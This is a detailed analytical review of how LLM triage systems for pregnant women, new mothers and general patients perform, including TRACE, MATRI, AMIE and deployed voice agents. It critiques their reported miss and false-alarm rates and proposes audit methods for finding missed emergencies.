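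General triage scales can include exceptions for pregnancy, but these don't always match obstetric advice. Under the ESI handbook, a systolic pressure above 150 automatically qualifies for level 2. A woman at 145/92 with a severe headache falls below that cutoff, though ACOG would have her transported immediately. An experienced nurse would probably still assign level 2 because the situation is high-risk, but software that applied only the written cutoff would not.

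### Noora Health's rules

The most detailed evidence on triage agents in maternal care comes from Noora Health, a non-profit that teaches families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns. After going home, families send its nurses more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. The messages are short, often mix languages, and usually spell Indian languages in Roman letters. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Noora built a system to flag emergencies for the nurses and then replaced it. Nine of the ten authors work for Noora, and the other works for the Agency Fund.

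The old system gave an LLM the message and a list of danger signs, and asked whether this was an emergency. Noora's clinicians also consider which symptoms occur together, how far along the pregnancy is and how old the baby is. Nobody had written this reasoning down, so they turned it into 231 rules. Under these rules, burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only with a fever, and reduced movement of the baby is an emergency only after the first three months. Leg swelling after birth becomes an emergency if the woman also has chest pain or trouble breathing, because a clot may have reached her lungs.

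The new system, TRACE, separates reading from deciding:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since succeeded, translates the message into English.
2. The LLM picks out symptoms from a fixed list of 184, with the help of 745 examples of how patients phrase them. It also extracts context, such as the stage of pregnancy.
3. A conventional program combines these with the patient's stored profile and the type of care she enrolled in, and checks them against the rules.
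4. If a rule applies, the nurse sees an emergency flag.

TRACE follows a fixed sequence, so it is a workflow rather than an agent. The team tested it on 427 real messages, of which two clinicians had judged 147 to be emergencies. They also tested the old system, and a version in which the LLM read the rules and made the decision itself. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| System | Emergencies caught, of 147 | False alarms, of 280 other messages | Share of flags that were false |
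|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with a list of danger signs | 83 (56.5%) | 44 | 35% |
| LLM with the clinicians' rules | 123 (83.7%) | 87 | 41% |
| TRACE | 119 (81.0%) | 73 | 38% |

The improvement came from writing the rules rather than from taking the decision away from the LLM. With the rules, the LLM caught 40 more emergencies and raised 43 more false alarms, which is a very good trade. TRACE caught four fewer emergencies than the LLM with the same rules and raised 14 fewer false alarms. If a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the LLM with the rules did better, but a difference of four emergencies could easily be chance. Jagga and colleagues chose TRACE mainly because they can trace each of its mistakes to a particular step.

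Part of the improvement probably reflects agreement with Noora's protocol. The clinicians who set the correct answers work for Noora and follow the protocol written down in the rules, so an LLM with the rules has an advantage that is weak evidence of how patients fared. The two clinicians disagreed on 17% of messages, and the senior clinician's answer counted for those.

TRACE missed 19% of emergencies overall (95% interval 13% to 26%). It missed about 3 of 32 emergencies in high-risk pregnancies, about 13 of 54 in routine pregnancy care, and about 5 of 38 in care after birth. Nearly half of the flags in care after birth were false. The groups are too small to rank with confidence.

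TRACE caught exactly as many emergencies when the team stopped it from extracting the stage of pregnancy and similar facts from the message. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings about context, because TRACE still had the stored profile and the type of care. The test shows only that the message rarely added context that Noora didn't already have. A general clinic starts with less context, so extracting it from the message may matter more there.

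### Four mistakes, including a blood pressure of 167

Jagga and colleagues list four of TRACE's mistakes on the 342 messages they used to develop it:

| Message, in short | What happened | Result | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pregnant woman's blood pressure has risen to 167 | The LLM extracted severe hypertension and pregnancy, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk | Missed | Widen the rule to all pregnancies |
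| Nine months are complete and the operation date has passed | The list had no symptom for an overdue pregnancy | Missed | Add the symptom and a rule |
| What should be done if the baby's lungs are swollen in the fifth month? | The LLM took a hypothetical question about the fetus for breathlessness in the mother | False alarm | Extract only symptoms that patients report |
| Bleeding continues a month after a cesarean | The rule covered any prolonged bleeding | False alarm | Narrow the rule |

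The blood pressure case is the most worrying. At a reading of 167, ACOG recommends starting treatment within the hour, even if the woman has no symptoms. The LLM interpreted her message correctly and inferred that she was pregnant. Her profile didn't show this because Noora, a service for mothers, had enrolled her under general health with no due date. The program then disregarded the danger because of that enrollment category, another failure caused by an incomplete record.

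An LLM might miss a case like this in some runs and catch it in others, whereas TRACE's fixed rule would miss every woman in that category with that reading until a clinician widened it. After the change, TRACE should catch all of them whose reading the LLM extracts correctly.

Rules can also be checked in a way that LLMs can't. A short script could list which of the 1,472 combinations of 184 symptoms and eight types of care raise no alarm. A clinician reading that list would probably question "severe hypertension, general health". There are too many pairs of symptoms to review by hand, but a clinician could review the most dangerous single symptoms.

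Adding a rule doesn't affect how the LLM extracts symptoms from messages, but it can change the triage decisions. A new rule can cause false alarms, and narrowing one, as Jagga and colleagues propose for bleeding after a cesarean, can cause misses. Their claim that clinicians can add rules without causing new errors elsewhere or paying for another evaluation therefore holds only for the extraction. Noora could check the decisions after each change at almost no cost by storing the symptoms already extracted from its labeled messages and rerunning the rules on them, since the program applies the rules without an LLM.

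### The test and 152,421 live messages

Noora began using TRACE with patients in June 2026. It has since sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%). Nurses marked about 5,080 of those flags (17.8%) as over-escalations. In the test, 38% of flags were false.

The drop is surprising because 34% of the test messages were emergencies, an unusually high share. A lower share in real use should make more of the flags false. The two sets of messages must also differ in other ways. In the test, TRACE flagged 26% of the messages that weren't emergencies. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 26% of all messages in live use, however few were emergencies, but it flagged only 18.7%.

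The most likely explanation for the lower flag rate is that live messages are easier, with more questions about diet or feeding that wouldn't trigger a false emergency flag. Clinicians have also added 48 rules since the launch and may have corrected others. It isn't certain that either explains why nurses rejected so few of the flags. Nurses see TRACE's answer before giving their own, and Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure make mistakes and don't always follow the protocol. If 38% of live flags were in fact false, nurses rejected a little under half of those. The true share of false flags could be between the nurses' rejection rate and 38%, or outside that range.

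The claim about misses is even weaker. Jagga and colleagues report that missed emergencies have not increased. Their evidence is that nurses didn't report more of them than under the old system. They don't give the number of misses, so the miss rate can't be calculated. The old system also missed 64 of the 147 test emergencies. If nurses noticed most misses, their reports of them should have fallen by more than half when TRACE replaced it, but Jagga and colleagues say only that the reports didn't rise.

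The old system's history gives another reason for doubt. Noora had tuned it to catch as many emergencies as possible, and the complaint from daily use was that it raised too many alarms. But the test then showed that it missed 44% of emergencies. Misses are easier to overlook than false alarms, which annoy the nurse who has to deal with them. This is a milder form of verification bias because Noora's nurses answer every question, so a miss should usually mean a delayed response rather than none.

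If TRACE catches 81% of live emergencies, as in the test, and 62% to 82% of its flags are correct, then it has missed roughly 4,200 to 5,500 emergencies since June, or 3% to 4% of the messages it didn't flag. If two clinicians labeled a random 1,000 of those unflagged messages, they should expect to find 30 to 45 missed emergencies, enough for a useful estimate. A sample that small is enough only because emergencies are common at Noora, which is partly because its protocol counts anything that needs immediate in-person attention as an emergency.

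Noora plans to check how accurate the nurses' corrections are and to measure the effect of the whole chatbot on patients in a randomized trial.

### A chatbot that sorts by stage of pregnancy

Unlike TRACE, which advises nurses, the chatbot MATRI answers women directly, also on WhatsApp in India. Jha, Jain and colleagues first described the chatbot in *MATRI* (March 2026). The team comes from Carnegie Mellon University, two Indian health institutions and Nivi, the company that runs the platform.

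MATRI first checks the message for clues to the woman's stage, such as a week of pregnancy or a mention of a newborn. It then checks for signs of danger, using thresholds that depend on the stage. If the message looks dangerous, MATRI sends a reply that experts wrote in advance. Otherwise, an LLM writes an answer from approved guidelines, and MATRI checks that answer for signs of danger before sending it. The team used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for its controlled tests.

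For the triage test, experts described 150 invented patients, and the team sent MATRI each patient's question in English, Hindi and Assamese. Of the 450 messages, 270 were from women who needed care the same day or immediately. MATRI gave an ordinary answer to 31 of these 270 (11.5%) and raised a false alarm for 24 of the other 180 (13.3%). The 270 urgent messages describe only 90 patients, so the results are less certain than they would be with 270 different patients.

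MATRI recognized that care was needed in 97% of immediate emergencies and 80% of same-day cases. But the 97% includes 14 women who were told to seek care the same day when they needed it at once. MATRI gave an ordinary answer to another four immediate emergencies. The published rates suggest there were about 135 messages describing immediate emergencies, so the miss rate for them was about 13%, not 3%. Same-day care can be too late for a woman with a blood pressure of 160, because the target is to treat her within the hour.

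Of MATRI's 263 alarms, 103 came from the stage-based check on the patient's message and 160 from the check on the LLM's draft answer. Even if all 103 were correct, the stage-based check alone would have caught at most 38% of the women who needed care. The LLM, or the check on its answer, detected danger that the rules and symptom matching had missed.

Noora's test showed that an LLM without clinicians' rules can miss emergencies that the rules describe, and MATRI's showed that rules can miss emergencies that an LLM catches. A safer design would let either one flag an emergency. In TRACE, the LLM can't do this, so a blood pressure reading of 167 isn't flagged if no rule matches it. Letting the LLM flag messages would add false alarms, but a clinic could limit them by allowing it to flag only a short list of symptoms, including severe hypertension.

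One study also gives a good reason not to leave the blood pressure cutoff to an LLM's judgement. Cristofor, Onicescu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models*, asked eight LLMs for the risk of early pre-eclampsia in 129 invented pregnancies, changing one risk factor at a time. Judged against a well-tested statistical model, the better LLMs were usually right about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk, but much less accurate about how strongly. The study concerns screening in the first three months rather than triage. But deciding whether a reading of 150 is dangerous six days after birth also depends on how much it raises the risk, and clinicians have already set a cutoff for this.

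MATRI's team also ran it on 781 real questions from the platform. It sent 17 women a prewritten reply, and experts agreed with 15 of these decisions, including all four emergencies. Nobody systematically searched the other 764 questions for missed emergencies, so its miss rate on real questions is unknown.

Neither system was designed to ask the patient for missing information before deciding. Noora's nurses ask follow-up questions, but TRACE has to answer "emergency" or "not an emergency" from the information it has. *Script Gap* (2025), an earlier study of maternal messages in Indian languages, used a prompt with a third option, "Insufficient Information", and told the LLM to choose "Emergency" when it could not decide between the two. That default is sensible for a symptom that could be dangerous, provided a nurse reads the message soon.

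### Tests that leave pregnancy out

Women's health benchmarks contain too few emergencies to give a reliable miss rate for pregnancy. In Gruber and colleagues' benchmark, from the company Lumos AI, nine of the 96 prompts test whether a model recognizes urgency. Experts wrote 345 questions, gave each to one randomly chosen model, and kept only those that drew a bad answer. The 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed about 60% of the prompts. Selecting questions this way finds weaknesses efficiently but makes the failure rate far higher than it would be for ordinary questions.

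Gruber and colleagues found that models failed more often on prompts about incorrect treatment (76%) and outdated guidelines (69%) than on those about missed urgency, which they call a universal weakness. A single evaluator marked the answers and looked only for the error that the original expert had found, so an answer could pass with a different dangerous mistake in it.

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models in March 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Only two of its 47 questions target missed urgency: a fever after egg retrieval, and severe pre-eclampsia at 34 weeks. Models passed the urgency criterion in 88.7% to 100% of their answers, but the criterion applied to all 47 questions, including one about whether heat from a laptop affects fertility. A model that missed both emergencies in all three of its answers to each question could still have scored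 95.7%.

The instructions in that test also told the models to act as specialists in women's health, to flag emergencies and not to ask questions, so the models did not have to find out for themselves that the patient was pregnant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, including its own, and a second LLM agreed with its overall verdict only about half the time.

General triage tests mostly leave out pregnant women and new mothers. None of the six emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test involved pregnancy, and the patients in the Sentinel test by Kim and colleagues had an average age of 70. Sentinel may never have been tested on a new mother, but a clinic could easily assume that its results apply to one who measures her blood pressure at home, because it read blood pressures all day.

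TRACE and MATRI are at least tested on maternal messages. Their task is also easier, because nearly everyone who writes to them is pregnant, has recently given birth or is caring for a newborn. A woman who doesn't know she is pregnant, or doesn't think it worth mentioning, is much more likely to write to a general clinic or an ordinary chatbot.

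## Trials with people and observation in clinics

In most tests so far, researchers wrote the patient's message and knew which facts mattered. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the public talk to the models instead.

The team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants worked through up to two of ten invented scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each, they chose one of five levels of care, from self-care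 to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had all agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each group produced 600 answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right urgency, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right urgency, participant with model | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |
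| Names a relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People who used a chatbot judged urgency about as well as the control group, and all four groups tended to underestimate it. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

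The fall in accuracy at identifying conditions, from about 95% to under 35%, probably overstates the problem, though it gets most of the attention. An answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, so a model could raise its score by listing several, while participants listed 1.33 on average. Urgency is a fairer comparison because both models and participants had to choose one level. Average accuracy on urgency fell from 56.3% to under 44.2%, and for Llama 3 the difference could have been due to chance.

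### Whose error was it?

The table shows two stages at which right answers were lost. Averaged over the three models, the share of right answers fell by about 26 percentage points before the model had named a relevant condition, and by at least another 34 points after it had.

Participants caused part of the earlier loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a single unimportant term in the message ("pre-eclampsia" in one case), and two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participants gave more details. In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency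 care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

It is harder to say whether users or models were responsible for the later loss, because the models gave laypeople a mix of correct and incorrect suggestions, and participants sorted them poorly. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions on participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had accepted every suggestion.

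When given the whole scenario, the models still chose the wrong level of urgency 44% of the time. Most of the errors in urgency would therefore have remained even if participants had told the models every fact.

An agent that reads records and pages clinicians might avoid some of both losses, but Bean and colleagues didn't test one. Their participants weren't ill or frightened, and developers have long since replaced all three models they tested. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction about getting the patient to medical care, but it describes this as a structured demonstration, which doesn't replace a new trial.

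The Oxford team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated participants chose the right urgency 57.3% of the time, well above the real ones. Their results on a scenario only weakly predicted how real people would do on it, and their success at naming conditions did not predict people's. They also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were right about urgency either every time or never. This is direct evidence against substituting simulated conversations for people, at least with a simulator as old as GPT-4o.

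How the developer structures a conversation seems to matter. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) covers 866 conversations that 802 American adults had in the Google Health app. Some used an agent that followed a set workflow to prepare them for an appointment, and others used a minimally prompted chatbot running on the same LLM. Both clinicians and users rated the agent higher. The task wasn't triage, but clinicians' and users' ratings weren't significantly correlated, which is a reason not to use patient satisfaction as a measure of safety.

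### A hundred patients in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent care appointment in the next five days had a text conversation with AMIE, which took their history and suggested possible diagnoses. Their own clinician could then read the transcript. The safety results cover all 100 patients, and the rest of the analysis covers the 98 who kept their appointment.

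A physician watched every conversation live over a shared screen, and none had to be stopped. The physician was supposed to stop a conversation if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if it badly distressed the patient, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

By the rule of three, the true rate of safety stops could be as high as about 3% even if there were none in 100 conversations. At a clinic with 10,000 such conversations a year, a 3% rate would mean 300 that needed stopping.

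That limit also applies only to the kind of patient in the study. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care. The team excluded women known to be pregnant, as the hospital's ethics board required, and people with mental health complaints. Participants had to have English as their primary language and use a laptop or desktop computer. During the conversations, two people turned out to meet an exclusion criterion, one because of a pregnancy and one because of a mental health problem. Both wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit written in the chart, a mismatch that a triage agent would have to handle.

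None of the participants went on to emergency care, and with no known emergencies in the study, AMIE's miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle a patient who needs emergency care remains unstudied. Their statement that conversational AI "can be safe" for most urgent care complaints is reasonable only for patients whom someone else has already triaged.

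Although there were no safety stops, the supervising physician spoke to the patient on three occasions, during or at the end of the conversation. One checked symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient didn't have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected a date. The first two are part of triage, and two in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

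AMIE's diagnoses were fairly good. Three physicians reviewed each chart eight weeks later. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. As in the tests with written cases, its confidence didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

### Agents already in use

*Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, December 3, 2026) reported that Duke would extend Sage, an AI voice agent built by Ellipsis Health, to all eight of its North Carolina locations. Sage collects information from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical. In a pilot, it cut the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil Science, 2026) gives that share as 75% before and 26% after, and reports a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours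 a year.

Out of every 1,000 calls, about 490 that used to go straight to a nurse no longer do. If nearly all of those are about parking and appointment times, this is a very good result, since nurses can reach sick callers sooner. But a chemotherapy patient who feels "a bit hot" and calls to move her appointment may have an infection that could kill her because the treatment is suppressing her immune system. If the agent handles only the request to reschedule, it misses an emergency, yet the call still counts as an improvement in the pilot figure.

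Yesil Science warns that fewer calls don't show that decisions are safer, and its account of the pilot doesn't include a count of missed emergencies. Duke may have such a count, but to be useful it would have to include the callers whom the agent didn't send to a nurse, and Duke would also have to report how long the others took to reach one.

The figures for other services have similar gaps. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Tom Health Cuts ER Trips by 28%* (2026), a company whose AI checks in with primary care patients between visits reduced emergency room trips by more than a quarter. Trips would fall if the service kept people well, but also if it told people with heart attacks to stay at home. The figure means little unless we know which trips patients avoided and what happened to them afterwards.

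*Reimagine Care Pitches a "Travel Desk" for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026) describes a company that combines AI-supported triage with oncology nurses. A large Texas practice has extended the service to patients receiving CAR T-cell therapy, which uses engineered immune cells and can cause life-threatening reactions. These patients are much more likely to be in danger than ordinary callers, so counting the dangerous cases missed among them would be unusually informative. Kim and colleagues report that Sentinel is also in live use, but their published figures come from a replay.

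Two other studies of systems in use come closer to examining triage decisions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared a questionnaire with an LLM conversation at Infermedica, which makes both and employs some of the researchers. The same statistical engine assigns the urgency in both. The study looked at what users reported and whether the care they meant to seek matched the recommendation, so it can't show whether the recommendation was right.

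*Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarizes an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that advises emergency department nurses. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. The improvement in accuracy is the most encouraging of the live results because it concerns the sickest patients rather than workload. But a nurse saw every patient in person, so the evaluation is weak evidence about an agent that answers messages by itself.

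### Reports of harm

No study in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. In one study, researchers individually reviewed 21 critical assessments and found none where the tool had compromised a patient's safety, a result compatible with a true rate of up to 13% among such assessments. In another, the tool underestimated urgency in 14 of 126 assessments, but none of those patients had life-threatening symptoms.

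I would not read much into this silence, as most of these studies weren't large enough to see a rare event.

 

Medical records also tend to list a missed emergency as a stroke or sepsis, with no link to a message that software marked as routine two days earlier.

Wrong answers are much better documented than injuries caused by them. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes triage mistakes that clinicians confirmed. In one, a person with heart disease mentions chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The model replies that the symptoms are "very consistent with anxiety" and recommends emergency care only if the person has new or severe chest pain, breathlessness, fainting or cold sweats. The clinicians objected that the model should have addressed the urgency first. This shows that the model gave bad advice, but not that anyone was harmed by following it.

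In the Kenyan clinics that Sivanathan and colleagues describe, harmful recommendations did reach clinicians treating real patients, but follow-up found no injuries.

### What a human reviewer adds

Brodeur and colleagues had a physician watch every conversation, which is about as much protection as review can give. But this takes far too much staff time for a service meant to save it. They also mention a less time-consuming arrangement at the company Alan Health, where a physician has to rate each of its chatbot's replies within 15 minutes.

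Many services will instead show a nurse only the messages that the agent flags. Her review reduces false alarms, but it can't reduce misses and may add some. Suppose 100 patients are in danger and the agent flags 81 of them, as TRACE did in its test. The nurse never sees the other 19. If she wrongly dismisses 5% of the emergencies she does see, the service misses about 23 in total. Jagga and colleagues describe a different arrangement at Noora Health, where nurses answer every question and can report emergencies that the software missed.

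Clinicians also don't always read the AI's output before a visit. In the Boston study, they returned surveys for 60 visits and said that for 16 of these they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. Staff had to email the transcripts, so clinicians would probably read them more often in a better-integrated system. Still, a clinic that relies on human review should measure how often it happens.

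Trust in the agent is a subtler problem. In Boston, patients' attitudes to AI improved after a single conversation and stayed that way after they had seen their clinician. The supervising physicians thought AMIE was thorough but warned against relying on it too much. Reviewers are likely to become careless after months of correct answers because they would rarely find a miss, although neither finding shows this. If 1 in 1,000 messages is dangerous and the agent misses 10% of those, a nurse who carefully reads 200 unflagged messages a day would find a miss about once every 50 working days and nothing on the rest.

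Too little trust in an AI can be as harmful as too much. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone either way. Triage would likewise be less safe if a nurse overruled a good agent's correct alarms.

There is better evidence for alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so many alarms are false, but most of it comes from other software. *CARE-Bench* cites research on medication warnings, which are often inappropriate and which clinicians override at high rates. A triage alarm is a different kind of interruption, but a nurse has little reason to treat it differently if nearly all triage alarms are false. Kim and colleagues point to a sepsis detector, COMPOSER-LLM, that substantially reduced false alarms by having an LLM search for more clinical information when the first prediction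 was uncertain.

### How a clinic could find its misses

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found that reviews of health chatbots consistently identify the lack of assessment after launch as a critical gap. Four methods would help fill this gap, and a clinic probably needs all of them.

In a silent run before launch, the agent reads live messages and records its decisions while staff triage every patient as usual without seeing its answers. The agent therefore can't affect anyone's care or influence which patients get a closer look. The clinic should decide in advance what result would be good enough, because a poor result is otherwise easy to explain away. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, researchers set limits before testing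 a system on simulated patients. The system met its limit for over-triage but failed the limits for under-triage of urgent and non-urgent cases.

A clinic that gets 1,000 messages a day, one of them dangerous, needs about ten months to collect the 299 emergencies that could show that the miss rate is below 1%. The developer may well have replaced the model by then.

**Random audits.** After launch, clinicians can check a random sample of the messages the agent didn't flag. Suppose they read 500, and 1 in 1,000 messages is dangerous. Even if the agent misses every emergency, the sample should contain only about half a dangerous case:

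| Agent's miss rate | Missed emergencies expected in 500 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

An audit will most likely find no misses for any of the three agents, so a clean result hardly helps to tell them apart. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the clinic would have to read about 3,000 messages if the agent misses every dangerous case, and about 30,000 if it misses 10% of them. Reading 30,000 messages at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

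Sampling where danger is more common works much better. If the agent caught no emergencies, perhaps 1 in 50 unflagged messages would be dangerous among those from women who gave birth in the past six weeks and mention a headache or breathlessness. An audit of 500 such messages would then contain about ten emergencies and almost certainly reveal the problem. If the agent missed 10% of emergencies, the audit would have about a 63% chance of including at least one missed emergency. But this sample leaves out any woman whose record doesn't mention the birth, so the clinic still needs some random checks drawn from all unflagged messages.

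The clinic can also search hospital records for patients who visited an emergency department soon after the agent told them to wait. Suppose the agent leaves 99,000 messages unflagged, 40 of them from patients in danger. If 1% of the senders visit an emergency department within a week, reviewers have 990 charts to read. If those charts include 36 of the 40 missed cases, reviewers will find about one missed case in every 28 charts, compared with one in about 2,500 if they sampled the unflagged messages at random.

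One study in the primary care review linked triage results to emergency visits, but only for patients the tool had flagged. Of those it classed as emergencies, 53% had no emergency department visit within 48 hours. The tool may have been too cautious, or the patients may have ignored it or gone somewhere else. Checking for emergency visits among unflagged patients would give better evidence about misses. It would still overlook people who died at home or used another hospital, and reviewers would have to judge whether each emergency was already detectable when the patient wrote.

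A single clinic may see too few emergencies in a rare group to measure how often an agent misses them. If a clinic sees 100 emergencies a year and only three are in women who have recently given birth, the agent could catch all three and still have a true miss rate of up to 63% in that group. To get a useful estimate, clinics that use the same agent would have to pool their counts for each group and agree on what counts as a miss.

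Model updates further reduce the number of cases available to judge each version. Halfway through the Boston study, AMIE was responding too slowly, so the team switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. Each version had no safety stops in 50 conversations, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. A clinic can't wait for hundreds of emergencies to test each update, but it can save every miss it finds and rerun those cases on the new version before any patient uses it.
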